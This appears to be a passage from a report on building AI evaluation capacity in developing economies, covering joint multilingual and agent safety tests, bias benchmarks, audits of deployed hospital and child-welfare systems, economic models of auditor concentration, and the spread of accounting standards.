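Kenya's role grew from the multilingual test to the agent test. In the multilingual test, Singapore generated the answers and wrote the guide for judging them, while Kenyan staff judged the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis for that language. For the agent test, Kenyan staff wrote ten new tasks about phishing, impersonation and other fraud, along with the simulated tools an agent would need. These tasks made up about an eighth of the fraud tasks and covered risks that Kenyans had chosen themselves. France's was the only other institute outside the leadership to contribute new tasks.

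Singapore ran Kenya's tasks and scored them with its own instruments. Of the four institutes outside the leadership that contributed substantially to the design of the agent test, only Kenya's has no record of running a model. It has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but the public record shows no computing power of its own.

Kenya has no documented model runs, but this is weak evidence that it couldn't run the tests, because Canada has none either. Canada translated and judged answers in Cantonese and Farsi and helped to analyse the cyberattack tests, and its institute, with about $7 million a year, could surely have paid for some runs. Canada and Kenya may each have agreed to specialise in languages. Adan and colleagues say that the documents can't settle this, and that "not documented" means unreported rather than absent.

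They also found no documented right for Kenya to repeat the multilingual test. Kenya may not have needed one, because both models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, have downloadable weights. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) also reports that Singapore put the questions and metrics into an open-source toolkit. A Kenyan team could have rerun the test if it had an engineer and money for computing. The agent test would have been harder to repeat in full because one of its two agents was a closed model.

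### Languages, caste and imported tests

In both joint tests, an AI model marked the answers, and people who knew each language then marked them independently. The gap between the two sets of marks is a useful measure of how far an evaluator could rely on automated marking.

In the multilingual test, human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, averaged across languages. Every language came within about 10 to 15 percentage points of English. The weakest results were for "jailbreaks", prompts meant to trick a model into ignoring its rules. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of these acceptably. The automated judge disagreed with the human reviewers most often in Japanese (18.9% of answers) and Telugu (15.0%). In Kiswahili the rate was no higher than 5%, but the judge still made some odd mistakes,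 such as recording that the model hadn't refused when its answer opened with the Kiswahili for "Sorry, I can't".

The automated judges disagreed with people more often in the agent test. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of two agents on 156 tasks in each language, with two models as judges. Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili had the highest rates of disagreement in most categories. In Kiswahili, one judge disagreed with the Kenyan reviewers on 38% of tasks and the other on 42%. The lowest rates in any language were 15% and 23%. In Hindi, the weaker judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 52% of the tasks on leaks of sensitive information, which is no better than chance. That judge's developer says it supports only English.

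These rates don't mean the agents behaved unusually badly in Kiswahili. The stronger agent passed 51% of the Kiswahili tasks, against an average of about 46% across all languages. A distant evaluator using only automated judges wouldn't have known whether to trust that result. The human marks aren't perfect either, since reviewers disagreed about borderline cases and some tasks failed for technical reasons, such as missing files. Each result also comes from a single run.

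Adan and colleagues point out that the scorers did worst in the languages of the countries with the least control over the agent test. The exercise covered Hindi and Telugu even though India isn't a participant. The multilingual test fits this pattern less well, because the worst scoring was in Japanese and Japan was one of the leaders. Lack of control may have made scoring problems harder to fix, but it probably didn't cause them.

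Even a well-translated question can make no sense where people use it. In the multilingual test, one prompt assumed that copyright still protected T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian reviewers pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping someone copy the poem there was harmless. Questions about fraud, privacy and medical advice raise similar problems because the right answer depends on local law and custom.

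India's version of the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) shows how much an imported test can miss. The original asks questions with and without enough evidence to answer them. A question might describe two people of different religions in a shop where something has gone missing, and ask who took it. Without more facts, the right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that regularly names the person from one religion is relying on a stereotype. A second version adds facts that identify the thief, to check whether the model follows the evidence. As *Inspect India Evals* (2026) explains, the original and similar tests use American social categories. A model could score perfectly on them and still assume that the thief was a Dalit, a member of the castes at the bottom of the traditional hierarchy.

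*BharatBBQ* (Tomar, Sahoo and Bhattacharyya, 2025), an Indian adaptation of the BBQ bias test, has more than 49,000 questions in each of eight languages and covers 13 kinds of identity, including caste and region. The five families of open models tested showed significantly more bias in Indian languages than in English, so an English-only test with caste added would still have understated the problem. Tattle Civic Tech, a civil-society group, brought together Hindi-speaking social workers, journalists and people from affected communities, who wrote or adapted about 1,000 prompts on hate speech and sex-related crimes. India clearly has skilled evaluators, and open models let them work without a developer's permission.

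### What two audits of deployed systems found

Eticas has audited systems that hospitals and governments already use, whereas the benchmarks cover models. One was Robot Laura, the Brazilian hospital tool, which had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits at 40 centres by 2021. It uses a patient's last five sets of vital signs to warn staff if the patient seems likely to deteriorate. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned the audit, and Eticas analysed 2,874 records that the developer supplied from one hospital.

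The tool was trained to predict deaths in hospital, and it overpredicts them by design so that it misses fewer. It predicted that 31.2% of men would die, when 17.4% did, and that 26.2% of women would, when 12.3% did. This kept the rate of missed cases to 5% or 6% overall, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard report large differences between groups. Among patients aged 18 to 39, its warnings were right for 67.9% of the men it flagged but only 39.3% of the women. It was also 1.43 times as likely to miss a case among women of that age as in the comparison group. Eticas recommended that hospitals warn their staff about the higher error rates for younger women and that the developer recalibrate the tool. The records came from one site, and each hospital sets its own alert thresholds, so the size of the gap may differ elsewhere.

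The unreleased audit concerned a national system in Latin America that scores children for risk every month, using 280 variables from seven sources, including education and criminal records. The score predicted whether the authorities would place a child in a programme that involves separation from the family, but users understood it as a measure of the child's vulnerability. The developers had tried five targets and chosen the one that the model could predict best. Children whom the state had never noticed may be at the greatest risk, but they are likely to score low on such a measure.

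The system's headline accuracy was misleading as well. The developers reported a score of 0.94, which means that, given one child who was later separated and one who wasn't, the model ranks the first higher 94% of the time. But only about 3 children in 1,000 are separated, and local offices see alerts only for the top 5% of scores, a threshold at which the model detected 73% of cases. Out of 100,000 children, about 300 would be separated. The system would flag 5,000, catching 219 of the 300 and missing 81, and roughly 4,800 of the flagged children would never be separated. Some of those might still need help, but a caseworker who had heard only about the 0.94 would trust the alerts far too much.

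Eticas found other faults that would be hard to see without the data. The developers had left out indigenous status to prevent discrimination, but indigenous children still got higher scores. The system also scored children aged 16 and 17, although the training data contained no children of those ages.

Both audits show that detailed work is possible with modest resources, and Eticas's thirteen lighter assessments in Africa and Asia also identified practical fixes. For a Ugandan system that estimates coffee yields from photographs, the fixes included balancing men and women in the training data and removing farmers' identities before releasing any records. But Eticas started in Barcelona, so its record shows that a foreign specialist with a willing funder can evaluate systems in developing economies, and is weaker evidence of what local firms can do.

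### What practitioners report

Dias wrote her brief for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies, academics and civil society. She interviewed 20 practitioners in East and Southeast Asia, Latin America and Africa. They came from assurance firms, universities and civil-society groups, so they know the obstacles at first hand. But she doesn't say how many raised each point, and some points rest on a single interview.

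A shortage of skills is one obstacle, because courses are few and often too expensive. Dias adds that skilled people emigrate for better pay and careers, but she gives no numbers, and her source is a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, rather than her interviews. Strict professional standards could worsen the shortage, because many local practitioners have unusual career paths and no internationally recognised credentials.

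Many interviewees also saw a lack of computing power as a major problem, although some of the African projects managed with little. Even where a country has suitable processors, evaluators may not be able to get time on them.

Data law can add to the cost. AICE Africa, a research organisation in Kenya, used federated learning, a method that leaves the data on local devices, and blockchain cryptography to comply with Kenyan privacy law and with other countries' rules on keeping data within their borders. Dias says that anonymising the data could have given equivalent protection for a fraction of the price. Some data, such as the child-welfare records, does need strict protection, but it isn't clear that a rule protects anyone if it makes a safety test unaffordable.

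Demand for AI assurance is also weak. Few developing economies require it, and many of their policymakers see regulation as a threat to adoption. One interviewee said that mainly companies with international clients buy assurance, because they have to satisfy foreign rules such as the EU's AI Act. If so, European law creates much of the local market, and buyers have reason to prefer an evaluator known in Europe.

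### Skills, funding or control

The three explanations overlap. Dias emphasises shortages of skills and resources but also discusses weak demand. Galdon Clavell and Magaard accept that capacity is thin and argue that it follows "funded demand". Dias thanks Galdon Clavell and a colleague at Eticas for contributing to her brief, so these two accounts aren't fully independent. Adan and colleagues think the main problem is lack of control, which extra resources on the same terms wouldn't fix.

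A trial could help show whether skills, demand or control is the main constraint. A development bank could offer locally led teams several multi-year contracts, at good rates, to audit deployed systems. If skills are the main constraint, few competent teams would bid, or foreign subcontractors would do most of the work. If demand is the constraint, teams would bid and new firms would form within a few years. If control is the constraint, good teams would win the contracts, but agencies would refuse them records or clients would block publication. The bank would need to record who did the work, how often someone refused access, and whether the teams were still evaluating after the funding ended.

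Nobody seems to have run such a trial, but some existing cases show that a shortage of skills can't be the whole explanation in the larger countries. Besides the Indian and South African projects, a laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires reconstructed Argentina's teenage-pregnancy predictor from its published method and found that its training data was contaminated. These countries have strong universities, though, so their experience may not carry over to Malawi or Laos.

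Every one of Eticas's engagements happened because a development bank, aid agency or UN body chose to pay for it. This is good evidence that funding produces evaluations, but much weaker evidence that it produces local evaluators, because the funders hired Eticas.

Some evaluations fail despite enough money and skill because someone else controls access to the system or release of the findings. Amnesty International had the staff and funds to audit Samagra Vedika, a system in the Indian state of Telangana that matches people's records across databases. It didn't get access, so it published its method and its human-rights findings instead. In Buenos Aires, by contrast, a court ordered experts to examine the city's face-recognition system for finding fugitives. They found searches on more than 15,000 people who weren't on the list of fugitives, and the system was declared unconstitutional.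 The unreleased child-welfare audit had skilled auditors, a paying funder and broad access to data, but the public learned nothing from it for six years.

However, money can buy some of what Adan and colleagues call infrastructure authority. A team with enough unrestricted funding can rent processors and pay for commercial models instead of depending on credits, but it can't so easily buy access to an unreleased model, a ministry's records or the right to publish. The main constraint therefore probably depends on the kind of work. Access matters most for testing frontier models. To evaluate deployed systems, an evaluator needs both a paying client and access to records. For management certification, a shortage of trained staff at local certifiers may be the bigger problem.

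### Should development funders require evaluation?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard want funders to act first, because most governments in these regions haven't. Under their proposal, a grant or loan for an AI system would require independent evaluation and set aside money for it. The contract would guarantee in advance that the results would be published. Evaluators would focus on effects on people, funders would build AI risks into their existing checks, and some of the money would go into open tools that don't depend on one company.

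They estimate that dedicated funding for AI in development comes to $350 million to $600 million a year, from roughly a dozen institutions. If those institutions set aside 2% for evaluation (an invented figure), evaluators would share $7 million to $12 million a year, about the budget of one typical AI safety institute. That could pay for many audits of the size Eticas describes, although Eticas gives no prices.

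The proposal rests on two claims that need checking: that no major funder already makes independent evaluation a binding condition, and that a few funders support most of the important AI systems in these regions. The proposal qualifies the first claim with "to our knowledge" and cites programme documents rather than a survey of grant agreements, so there may be exceptions. The second is hard to reconcile with the proposal's own complaint that researchers can't find out who operates most of the 234 public-sector algorithms known in Latin America. National governments also spend heavily. Brazil's AI plan alone averages about $850 million a year, more than the whole estimate for development funding, and a donor's rule wouldn't apply to systems that Brazil buys with its own money. For those systems, the proposal suggests that governments could put the same conditions into public contracts.

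The best precedent for evaluators in developing economies comes from medicine. Journal editors began to require researchers to register trials in advance, and among large publicly funded heart trials in the United States, the share with positive results fell from 57% before mandatory registration to 8% afterwards. Other things changed over those years, so registration may not explain the whole fall. The case suggests that people who control something valuable, such as publication, can force disclosure without a law, but it doesn't show that local evaluators would do the checking.

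Funders may also dislike bad news about projects they have paid for. An international institution prompted the child-welfare audit of a system it had funded, but the report stayed private. A publication clause would address that problem, provided the funder couldn't waive it later.

The proposal is weakest on who would get the work. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say that evaluation capacity must be "built and held" in the regions where the systems operate, but they don't say how in any of their five conditions. A funder that wanted a credible report quickly would have good reason to hire a well-known foreign firm, quite possibly Eticas. To build local capacity, the contract would also have to reserve the lead role for a local team, pay for repeat evaluations over several years, and let that team keep the data, tools and publication rights it needs for the next evaluation.

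## Economic models of why auditing concentrates in a few firms

A funder that hires a well-known foreign firm over an unknown local one may be acting sensibly. Economists have long tried to explain why buyers of financial audits keep making that choice. In some models large auditors are more honest, in others they are cheaper, and in others catching up with them is too expensive for smaller firms. Which explanation is right matters for AI evaluation, where few specialists are large yet.

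### Large auditors have more to lose

*Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) argues that large auditors do better audits because they have more to lose from a bad one. An audit protects outsiders only if the auditor finds a problem and reports it. An auditor that reports a problem may lose the client, and an established client is valuable because the auditor has already learned its business and later audits bring in more than they cost. But if an auditor hides a problem to keep one client and the truth comes out, its other clients may leave.

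Suppose each client is worth $200,000 in future profit, and one demands that the auditor overlook a problem. If the auditor agrees, there is a 5% chance that the cover-up comes to light and every other client leaves. (These figures are invented.) An auditor with five clients would risk an expected loss of $40,000 (5% of $800,000) to keep $200,000, so agreeing is more profitable. With 500 clients, the expected loss is about $5 million, so the auditor does better to refuse. The break-even point is 21 clients.

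Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, is a counterexample to DeAngelo's argument. Enron's fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so Andersen should have stood up to Enron. But DeAngelo treats a firm as a single decision-maker, and the partners in Houston depended on Enron far more than the whole firm did.

A specialist in frontier testing can't have 21 clients because there are fewer than 21 frontier developers. With six equally valuable clients, a cover-up is profitable unless the chance of discovery is above 20%. An accounting firm that also tests models has thousands of other clients to lose, which is an argument for letting the Big Four test models. The argument is weak if those clients wouldn't care about a bad report from a small AI practice.

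Reputation also has to be profitable to be worth protecting. If many newcomers joined the reputable group and competed away its profits, each firm would have less to lose by signing a bad report. A policy of creating as many evaluators as possible could therefore make bad reports more likely.

### Concentration without better audits

Large firms might also dominate without doing better audits. *Concentration without differentiation* (Doogar and Easley, 1998) models auditors that sell identical audits and compete only on price. The firms differ in how many junior staff work under each partner, which affects their costs, and this difference alone produced market shares broadly like those of real American audit firms. At AI evaluators, human experts may soon supervise AI agents much as partners supervise junior staff, and a firm whose experts can each supervise more agents without missing their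 mistakes could charge less than its competitors.

Neither DeAngelo's model nor Doogar and Easley's explains how some firms became large. Sirois, Marmousez and Simunic (2016) make this criticism of DeAngelo's model in *Auditor Size and Audit Quality Revisited*. It also applies to Doogar and Easley's model, which takes each firm's staffing as given.

### How entry costs limit the number of firms

Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) starts with sunk costs, which a firm must pay to compete and can't recover if it leaves. In the simplest case, every firm pays the same entry cost, F, then sells the same service at the same running cost. Buyers spend a fixed total, S, whatever the price. The firms engage in Cournot competition, in which each decides how much to sell, given what the others are selling, and the price adjusts until buyers take it all.

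If N firms split total market revenue S equally, each receives S/N. Each keeps a fraction 1/N of that after running costs, which leaves S/N² to cover its entry cost F. New firms enter until S/N² falls to F, so the market supports about √(S/F) firms.

An illustrative market worth $400 million a year, with an entry cost of $4 million a year per firm, supports ten firms. Each earns $40 million in revenue and has $4 million left after other costs to cover the entry cost. A small country with a $4 million market and an entry cost of $1 million supports two. The number of firms grows more slowly than the market. If the entry cost stays the same, doubling the number of firms takes four times the revenue.

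In this model, tougher price competition leads to fewer firms, because thinner margins cover fewer firms' entry costs. If firms undercut each other until prices only cover running costs, only one can survive.

### What happens when firms compete on quality

In that simple case, a big enough market has room for any number of firms. This changes if firms can attract clients by spending more on quality, through better tests, training or even advertising. Sutton calls these costs endogenous because competition between the firms determines them. As the market grows, better quality wins more revenue, so every firm spends more, and a newcomer has to match that spending.

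In Sutton's version, quality u starts at 1 and its cost rises as u to the power γ. When γ is high, quality soon becomes very expensive to improve. At γ = 4.5, a 10% improvement raises the cost by about 54%.

Ellickson (2000), in *Vertical Product Differentiation and Competition in the Supermarket Industry*, goes through the derivation. Each firm improves its quality until a further small improvement would cost as much as it earned. A 1% improvement earns about 1% of 2S(N − 1)²/N³ and costs about 1% of γF, where F is now everything the firm spends on entry and quality. Free entry still makes F equal to S/N². Putting that in, S cancels out, which leaves:

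N + 1/N − 2 = γ/2

When γ = 4.5, there are exactly four firms in the model, since 4 + 0.25 − 2 = 2.25, which is half of γ. For there to be ten, γ would have to be 16.2, and a 10% improvement would then multiply the cost by nearly five.

The formula assumes that firms are identical and that all clients want the most quality per dollar. It also requires a particular ratio between the entry cost and the cost of quality. Otherwise, the formula gives only the number of firms that very large markets approach, as Sheldon (2008) explains in *The Biotechnology Sector*. Small markets follow the square-root rule because extra quality isn't profitable there. The table uses an entry cost of $4 million, γ = 4.5 and the required ratio.

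| Market revenue | Firms with entry costs only | Firms that also compete on quality | Fixed spending per firm when they do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $16 million | 2 | 2 | $4 million |
| $64 million | 4 | 4 | $4 million |
| $400 million | 10 | 4 | $25 million |
| $4 billion | 31 | 4 | $250 million |

Between the last two rows, each firm's spending rises tenfold, but its quality improves by only about two thirds. This can still be a good deal for buyers. In an example from *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare* (Ford and Stern, 2011), the number of firms fell and prices rose as the market grew, but quality per dollar kept improving.

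The evidence for Sutton's theory comes mostly from other industries. Sutton studied twenty food and drink markets in six countries. Ellickson compared supermarkets, which compete by building bigger stores with more products, with small grocery shops, which compete mainly on location. The top four supermarket chains held more than 30% of the local market however large it was, while the equivalent minimum for small groceries was below 10%. Auditing seems more like supermarkets. Sirois and colleagues cite a 1996 study of American cities by Penno and Walther, who found auditing more concentrated than law or advertising, and most concentrated in the largest cities.

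### Why small auditors survive

Sutton's basic model cannot explain the thousands of small accounting firms that exist alongside the Big Four. Sirois and colleagues add these firms by assuming that only some clients want, or can afford, an auditor with expensive technology, which they define as training, software, methods and brand. The other clients want an audit that just meets the rules. A few firms compete on quality for the demanding clients, and many small firms serve the rest.

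Suppose the demanding clients account for $300 million of the $400 million market. With γ = 4.5, four firms share that $300 million. Under the square-root rule, the other $100 million supports five small firms. If the whole market grows tenfold, the number of small firms rises to 15, but the top four still have 75% of the market. Britain's specialist AI assurance firms could multiply in the same way without reducing the largest firms' share.

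Medium-sized firms are consistent with the model if they are on their way to merging or growing, or if they are the high-quality choice for medium-sized clients. An evaluator in Nairobi could be the second kind, too small to serve OpenAI but the best available to a Kenyan bank.

In the thesis *Auditor size and audit quality revisited*, Sirois tested the model on local markets in the United States. In larger markets the extra fee for a Big Four audit was smaller, while the quality gap stayed the same, so clients got better value. Sirois concludes that worries about concentration may be overstated. But the model deliberately leaves out independence. It also assumes that whoever picks the auditor wants a good audit, which is a strong assumption when the company being examined makes the choice.

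Stricter rules can increase concentration by making more clients demanding. Sirois and colleagues cite studies that found the Big Four's combined market share to be higher in countries with stronger investor protection. Something similar could happen with frontier AI if regulators or insurers began to ask for higher levels of assurance, because evaluators would then have a strong reason to compete on quality. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels aren't feasible yet, and evaluators would need new methods to reach them.

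### Which costs of AI evaluation are fixed, and which are local

How far these models apply to AI depends on whether evaluators can spread their costs over many clients, and whether they can recover those costs if they leave the market. *Entry games and free entry equilibria* (Polo, 2019) explains why recovering costs matters. Suppose an evaluator pays $4 million for equipment that lasts four years. Trying the market for a year costs it $1 million if it can then resell the equipment for $3 million, but $4 million if it can't resell it. Where entry and exit are cheap enough, even a lone incumbent has to keep its prices down, because a newcomer could undercut it and then leave.

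| Cost | Spread over many clients? | Tied to a country? | Recoverable on exit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secure facilities | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Expert team | Yes | No, apart from visas and security clearances | Hardly: staff leave with their training |
| Tests and software | Yes, until models outgrow them | Only for language and culture | Hardly |
| Reputation | Yes | Partly | No |
| Computing | No, mostly bought for each test | No | Yes, if rented |
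| Knowledge of language and law | Yes, within the country | Yes | No |
| Access to records and affected people | Rarely | Yes | No |

Frontier testing has the highest fixed costs and the fewest clients. If six developers each paid $10 million a year (an invented figure) and an evaluator's fixed costs were $10 million, the square-root rule would give two firms, even without competition on quality. Polo's conditions for easy entry also fail here, because clients don't see a newcomer as a perfect substitute for METR and the newcomer can't rent a reputation.

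Specialisation could leave room for more firms. Sheldon describes a later version of Sutton's theory, in which heavy research spending doesn't concentrate an industry if progress in one line of research wins no customers from another. A better test for cyberattack skills doesn't replace a test for biological risk. The field could then have one or two leaders for each hazard, much as it does now with Irregular, SecureBio and Apollo Research.

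Agricultural biotechnology suggests that a market of separate specialists may not last. The industry began with many small start-ups in the 1980s. In the 1990s companies needed several kinds of patented knowledge at once, and found it easier to buy the start-ups than to license from them. From 1998 six firms ran over 80% of American trials of genetically modified crops. AI developers might likewise prefer one contract, one security review and one report covering every hazard. Brundage and colleagues suggest combining expertise through consortia and subcontracting, which would let the specialists stay separate.

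Audits of deployed systems have lower fixed costs, and more of those costs are local. If language and law kept their markets apart, ten small countries like the one above, each with a $4 million market and an entry cost of $1 million, would have two evaluators each, or 20 in all. If evaluators could work across all ten for the same entry cost, the combined $40 million market would support only six. Every buyer would have six evaluators to choose from instead of two, but at least four of the countries would have no evaluator of their own. Local barriers therefore protect local firms but raise prices for their clients.

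Firms that certify management processes have less reason to compete on audit quality, because a client either gets the certificate or doesn't. Many clients will want the cheapest valid one, which favours a large number of small certifiers. But Sutton developed the theory with advertising in mind, and a certificate from a well-known certifier may reassure a foreign customer more than an identical one from an unknown certifier. Exporters could end up using a few global brands while domestic clients use local firms.

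### What evaluations cost

Stanford's 2022 HELM benchmark run is a poor guide to today's prices. Its $38,001 in fees was part of the cost of 17.4 million queries, which Dias reports averaged about 700 tokens (word fragments) each. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

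This helps most when an older or smaller model is good enough, for example to sort the records in an audit of a hiring tool. Evaluators of frontier models have to run the newest model at its current price, and their tests have grown longer. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts by AI agents, or roughly $1.84 each. A similar sum paid for millions of answers in HELM. A single research task can cost more than one of these agent attempts. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI reported using thousands of dollars' worth of experiments to test whether two models could invent a good training method.

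Paying people can cost an evaluator more than running models. In *HCAST* (Rein and colleagues, 2025), METR measured how hard its tasks were by having skilled people attempt them 563 times, which took over 1,500 hours. At an illustrative $100 an hour, that would cost about $150,000, nearly four times the bill for the agent leaderboard.

A permanent organisation costs far more than any one test. Under Sutton's condition, four equal firms need a market 16 times as large as each firm's fixed costs. If each spent as much as the British AI Security Institute, £66 million a year, clients would have to pay them about £1.06 billion a year in total. This is a high estimate, because the institute does more than test models. If each spent $10 million, roughly the budget of a typical institute, they would need $160 million.

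### Open tools and AI agents

Free testing software lowers the cost of entry. Britain's institute gives away its testing framework, Inspect, and Singapore has released the toolkit from the joint multilingual test. A new evaluator can start from these and spend its money on people or local data.

Cheaper entry may not have a lasting effect on the number of firms, though. If the entry cost falls from $4 million to $1 million, the $400 million market supports 20 firms instead of ten under the square-root rule. But if the firms also compete on quality, and γ and the other costs of quality don't change, the same market still supports only four. A smaller market of $100 million, where extra quality isn't yet profitable, would have ten. Open tools could therefore bring in many new evaluators at first, followed by a shake-out as the market grows. Sheldon shows that low entry costs can produce this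 pattern in Sutton's model.

AI agents that design and run tests could change γ. If spending more on agents keeps producing better tests, quality becomes easier to improve, which lowers γ and favors the richest evaluators. A fall in γ from 4.5 to about 2.7 would reduce the number of firms from four to three. If everyone's agents soon stop improving at the same level, γ rises and the market can support more firms. Nobody has measured γ for AI evaluation, so we can't use the model to tell which outcome is more likely.

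Developers can use their unreleased models to run tests, an advantage no outsider can buy. Independent evaluators mostly have to rent agents from the companies they evaluate or use somewhat weaker open models. Established evaluators also have private test questions and records of earlier failures to check whether an agent's tests are any good. Some of that material goes out of date with each new generation of models, so their lead over newcomers isn't permanent.

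Automation is least reliable in some of the places that most lack evaluators. Automated judges did badly in Kiswahili in the joint agent test, so a small Kenyan firm would save less on marking than an American firm testing in English. But anyone building a better automated judge for Kiswahili needs answers marked by Kenyans, and a local firm could sell them.

Open tools will probably help new evaluators most with routine audits of deployed systems, where clients need competent work and local knowledge is useful. In frontier testing, agents seem more likely to help the groups that already have access and money. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) recommends public tools, accreditation, and help arranging relationships between evaluators and AI companies. The last two matter because free software doesn't give a newcomer a reputation or a model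 to test.

### What the models can't predict

Sutton's theory gives the minimum level of concentration for a market, but real markets can be well above it. Early firms may keep others out, or regulators may license only a few. The economic models also describe where a market settles in the long run, and AI evaluation may change too fast to settle. A public institute that tests AI models for free may shrink the market for private firms, or it may train people who later start their own.

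The models predict how many firms a market will have, but not where those firms will have their headquarters or staff. The number of evaluators therefore doesn't determine how many countries will have one. Ellickson found that the leading supermarket chains competed in the same neighbourhoods instead of dividing up territory, so a market with few firms can still have several in every town. Supermarkets have to be near their customers, however, and a frontier evaluator mostly doesn't. It may need to be near the developers instead, since Brundage and colleagues suggest showing auditors some sensitive material only on site.

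## Statistics on how accounting and auditing standards reached developing economies

Decades of records on a similar question in accounting may help predict which countries will have their own AI evaluators, which can't be determined from economic theory. International rules for company accounts (IFRS) and audits (ISA) reached most developing economies within about twenty years, but these countries often lacked the auditors and inspectors to put them into practice.

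### How the standards spread

Only six countries had adopted ISA in 1995, according to *Diffusion theory, transnational antecedents and International Standards on Auditing adoption*, but more than 100 had by 2014. IFRS spread over a shorter period. The International Accounting Standards Board, which writes them, was founded in 2001, and the European Union decided in 2002 to adopt them by 2005. Ramanna (2009), *Why do countries adopt IFRS?*, reported that nearly 70 countries required IFRS for all listed companies by early 2009. Several of the largest economies still required their own standards in 2007: Brazil, Canada, China, India, Japan and the United States.

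Countries adopted IFRS for different reasons. EU members had to follow the Union's decision, and many other countries hoped to attract foreign investment. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2022) describes a third group, which adopted the standards because the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund made adoption a condition of credit or aid.

More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use IFRS, according to the IFRS Foundation's *Accounting Standards Advisory Forum* page. The International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), which represents national accountancy bodies, applies a stricter test. Its *International Standards* (2024) counts a jurisdiction as a full adopter only if it has adopted the latest version of the whole set of standards. The table gives numbers of jurisdictions.

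| Standards or system | Full, 2019 | Full, end of 2023 | Partial, end of 2023 | None, end of 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFRS | 82 | 79 | 55 | 3 |
| ISA | 90 | 100 | 35 | 2 |
| Standards for educating accountants | 26 | 52 | 83 | 2 |
| Quality reviews of auditors' work | 65 | 73 | 58 | 6 |
| Investigation and discipline | 29 | 46 | 89 | 2 |

A country can lose its status as a full adopter of IFRS if it doesn't keep its standards up to date. IFAC's *International Standards* (2022) shows that the number of full adopters fell from 82 jurisdictions in 2019 to 72 in 2022. It later recovered to 79. IFAC attributes the decline since 2019 mainly to old translations and to delays for banks and insurers. North Macedonia's official version of IFRS, for example, was a 2009 translation until January 2025. *Why Do African Countries Adopt IFRS* (Boolaky, Tawiah and Soobaroyen, 2020) counted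 18 full adopters among 55 African countries in 2015. Another 48% of African countries used local standards.

Enforcement also lags behind adoption. While 100 jurisdictions have fully adopted ISA, only 46 jurisdictions have a system for investigating and disciplining accountants that fully meets IFAC's requirements. IFAC promotes all these standards and relies partly on information from its members, so it has little reason to understate adoption.

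### Why countries adopted them

Trade seems to partly explain why countries adopted IFRS so quickly. Ramanna and Sletten (2013), in *Network Effects in Countries' Adoption of IFRS*, studied 89 jurisdictions from 2003 to 2008, counting the EU and its close associates as one. They scored each jurisdiction 1 for no IFRS activity, 2 for partial or voluntary use, and 3 for full adoption, then tested whether a country's score rose as its trade with existing adopters grew as a share of its economy. Because they compared each country with itself over time, lasting differences between countries, such as legal tradition, can't explain the result.

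Adoption scores rose with trade, mostly in small economies. A move from the 25th to the 75th percentile of trade with IFRS adopters was associated with a rise of 0.46 in the smallest quarter of economies, but only 0.05 in the largest quarter. After Ramanna and Sletten controlled for changes of government, internet use, World Bank reviews and several other factors, the figures were 0.36 and −0.07. The 0.36 rise for small economies is about a third of the step from no activity to partial adoption. In 2006 the head of Ghana's accountancy body explained the decision to adopt IFRS by saying the country had "no choice but to wake up and join the bandwagon".

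Ramanna and Sletten describe adoption as self-reinforcing, but they concede that the EU and its associates may account for most of the effect. When they excluded trade with those countries, the effect weakened on one measure of trade and disappeared on the other. They also had too little data on foreign investment to include it, although investors are the main readers of company accounts.

The presence of the Big Four didn't predict adoption after controlling for the other factors, possibly because the firms were already nearly everywhere. At every level of adoption, at least half the countries had offices of EY, KPMG and PwC. Ramanna and Sletten couldn't get the same data from Deloitte.

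Other studies give more weight to outside pressure. *National Adoption of International Accounting Standards* (Judge, Li and Pinsker, 2010) compared 132 economies and found that foreign aid, imports and education predicted how fully a country adopted IFRS, after controlling for economic growth and the size of the stock market. The link with aid is hard to interpret. Donors may have pushed for IFRS, but countries that receive a lot of aid also tend to be poor and to lack elaborate standards of their own, so they have less to give up by switching.

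For auditing standards, creditors may matter more. Boolaky and Soobaroyen (2017), in *Adoption of International Standards on Auditing (ISA)*, scored 89 countries each year from 2009 to 2012, from 0 for no adoption to 4 for ISA required by law. The legal rights of lenders and borrowers had the strongest link to the score, with a t-value of 7.5 (above about 2 is conventionally significant). Foreign ownership of companies came next at 4.7, then foreign aid at 3.8 and democracy at 3.7. Education was barely significant at 2.0, and imports were not significant at 0.9. The model explained about a fifth of the variation between countries and years.

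Most of these links lost statistical significance when Boolaky and Soobaroyen controlled for whether a country was developed, developing or emerging. Only creditor rights and democracy stayed significant. Aid and foreign ownership may therefore have been proxies for a country's level of development. The main model also pools four years of data on institutions that barely change from year to year, which can inflate the t-values.

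The countries with the strictest laws didn't have the strongest audit professions. Boolaky and Soobaroyen count 11 of the 89 countries as requiring International Standards on Auditing (ISA) by law in 2012, all of them developing or emerging economies (though elsewhere the paper also gives Australia the top score). They warn that a high score doesn't mean good audits. Honduras scored 4, but a World Bank review that year concluded that the country still fell short of international practice.

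### What World Bank reviewers found in company accounts

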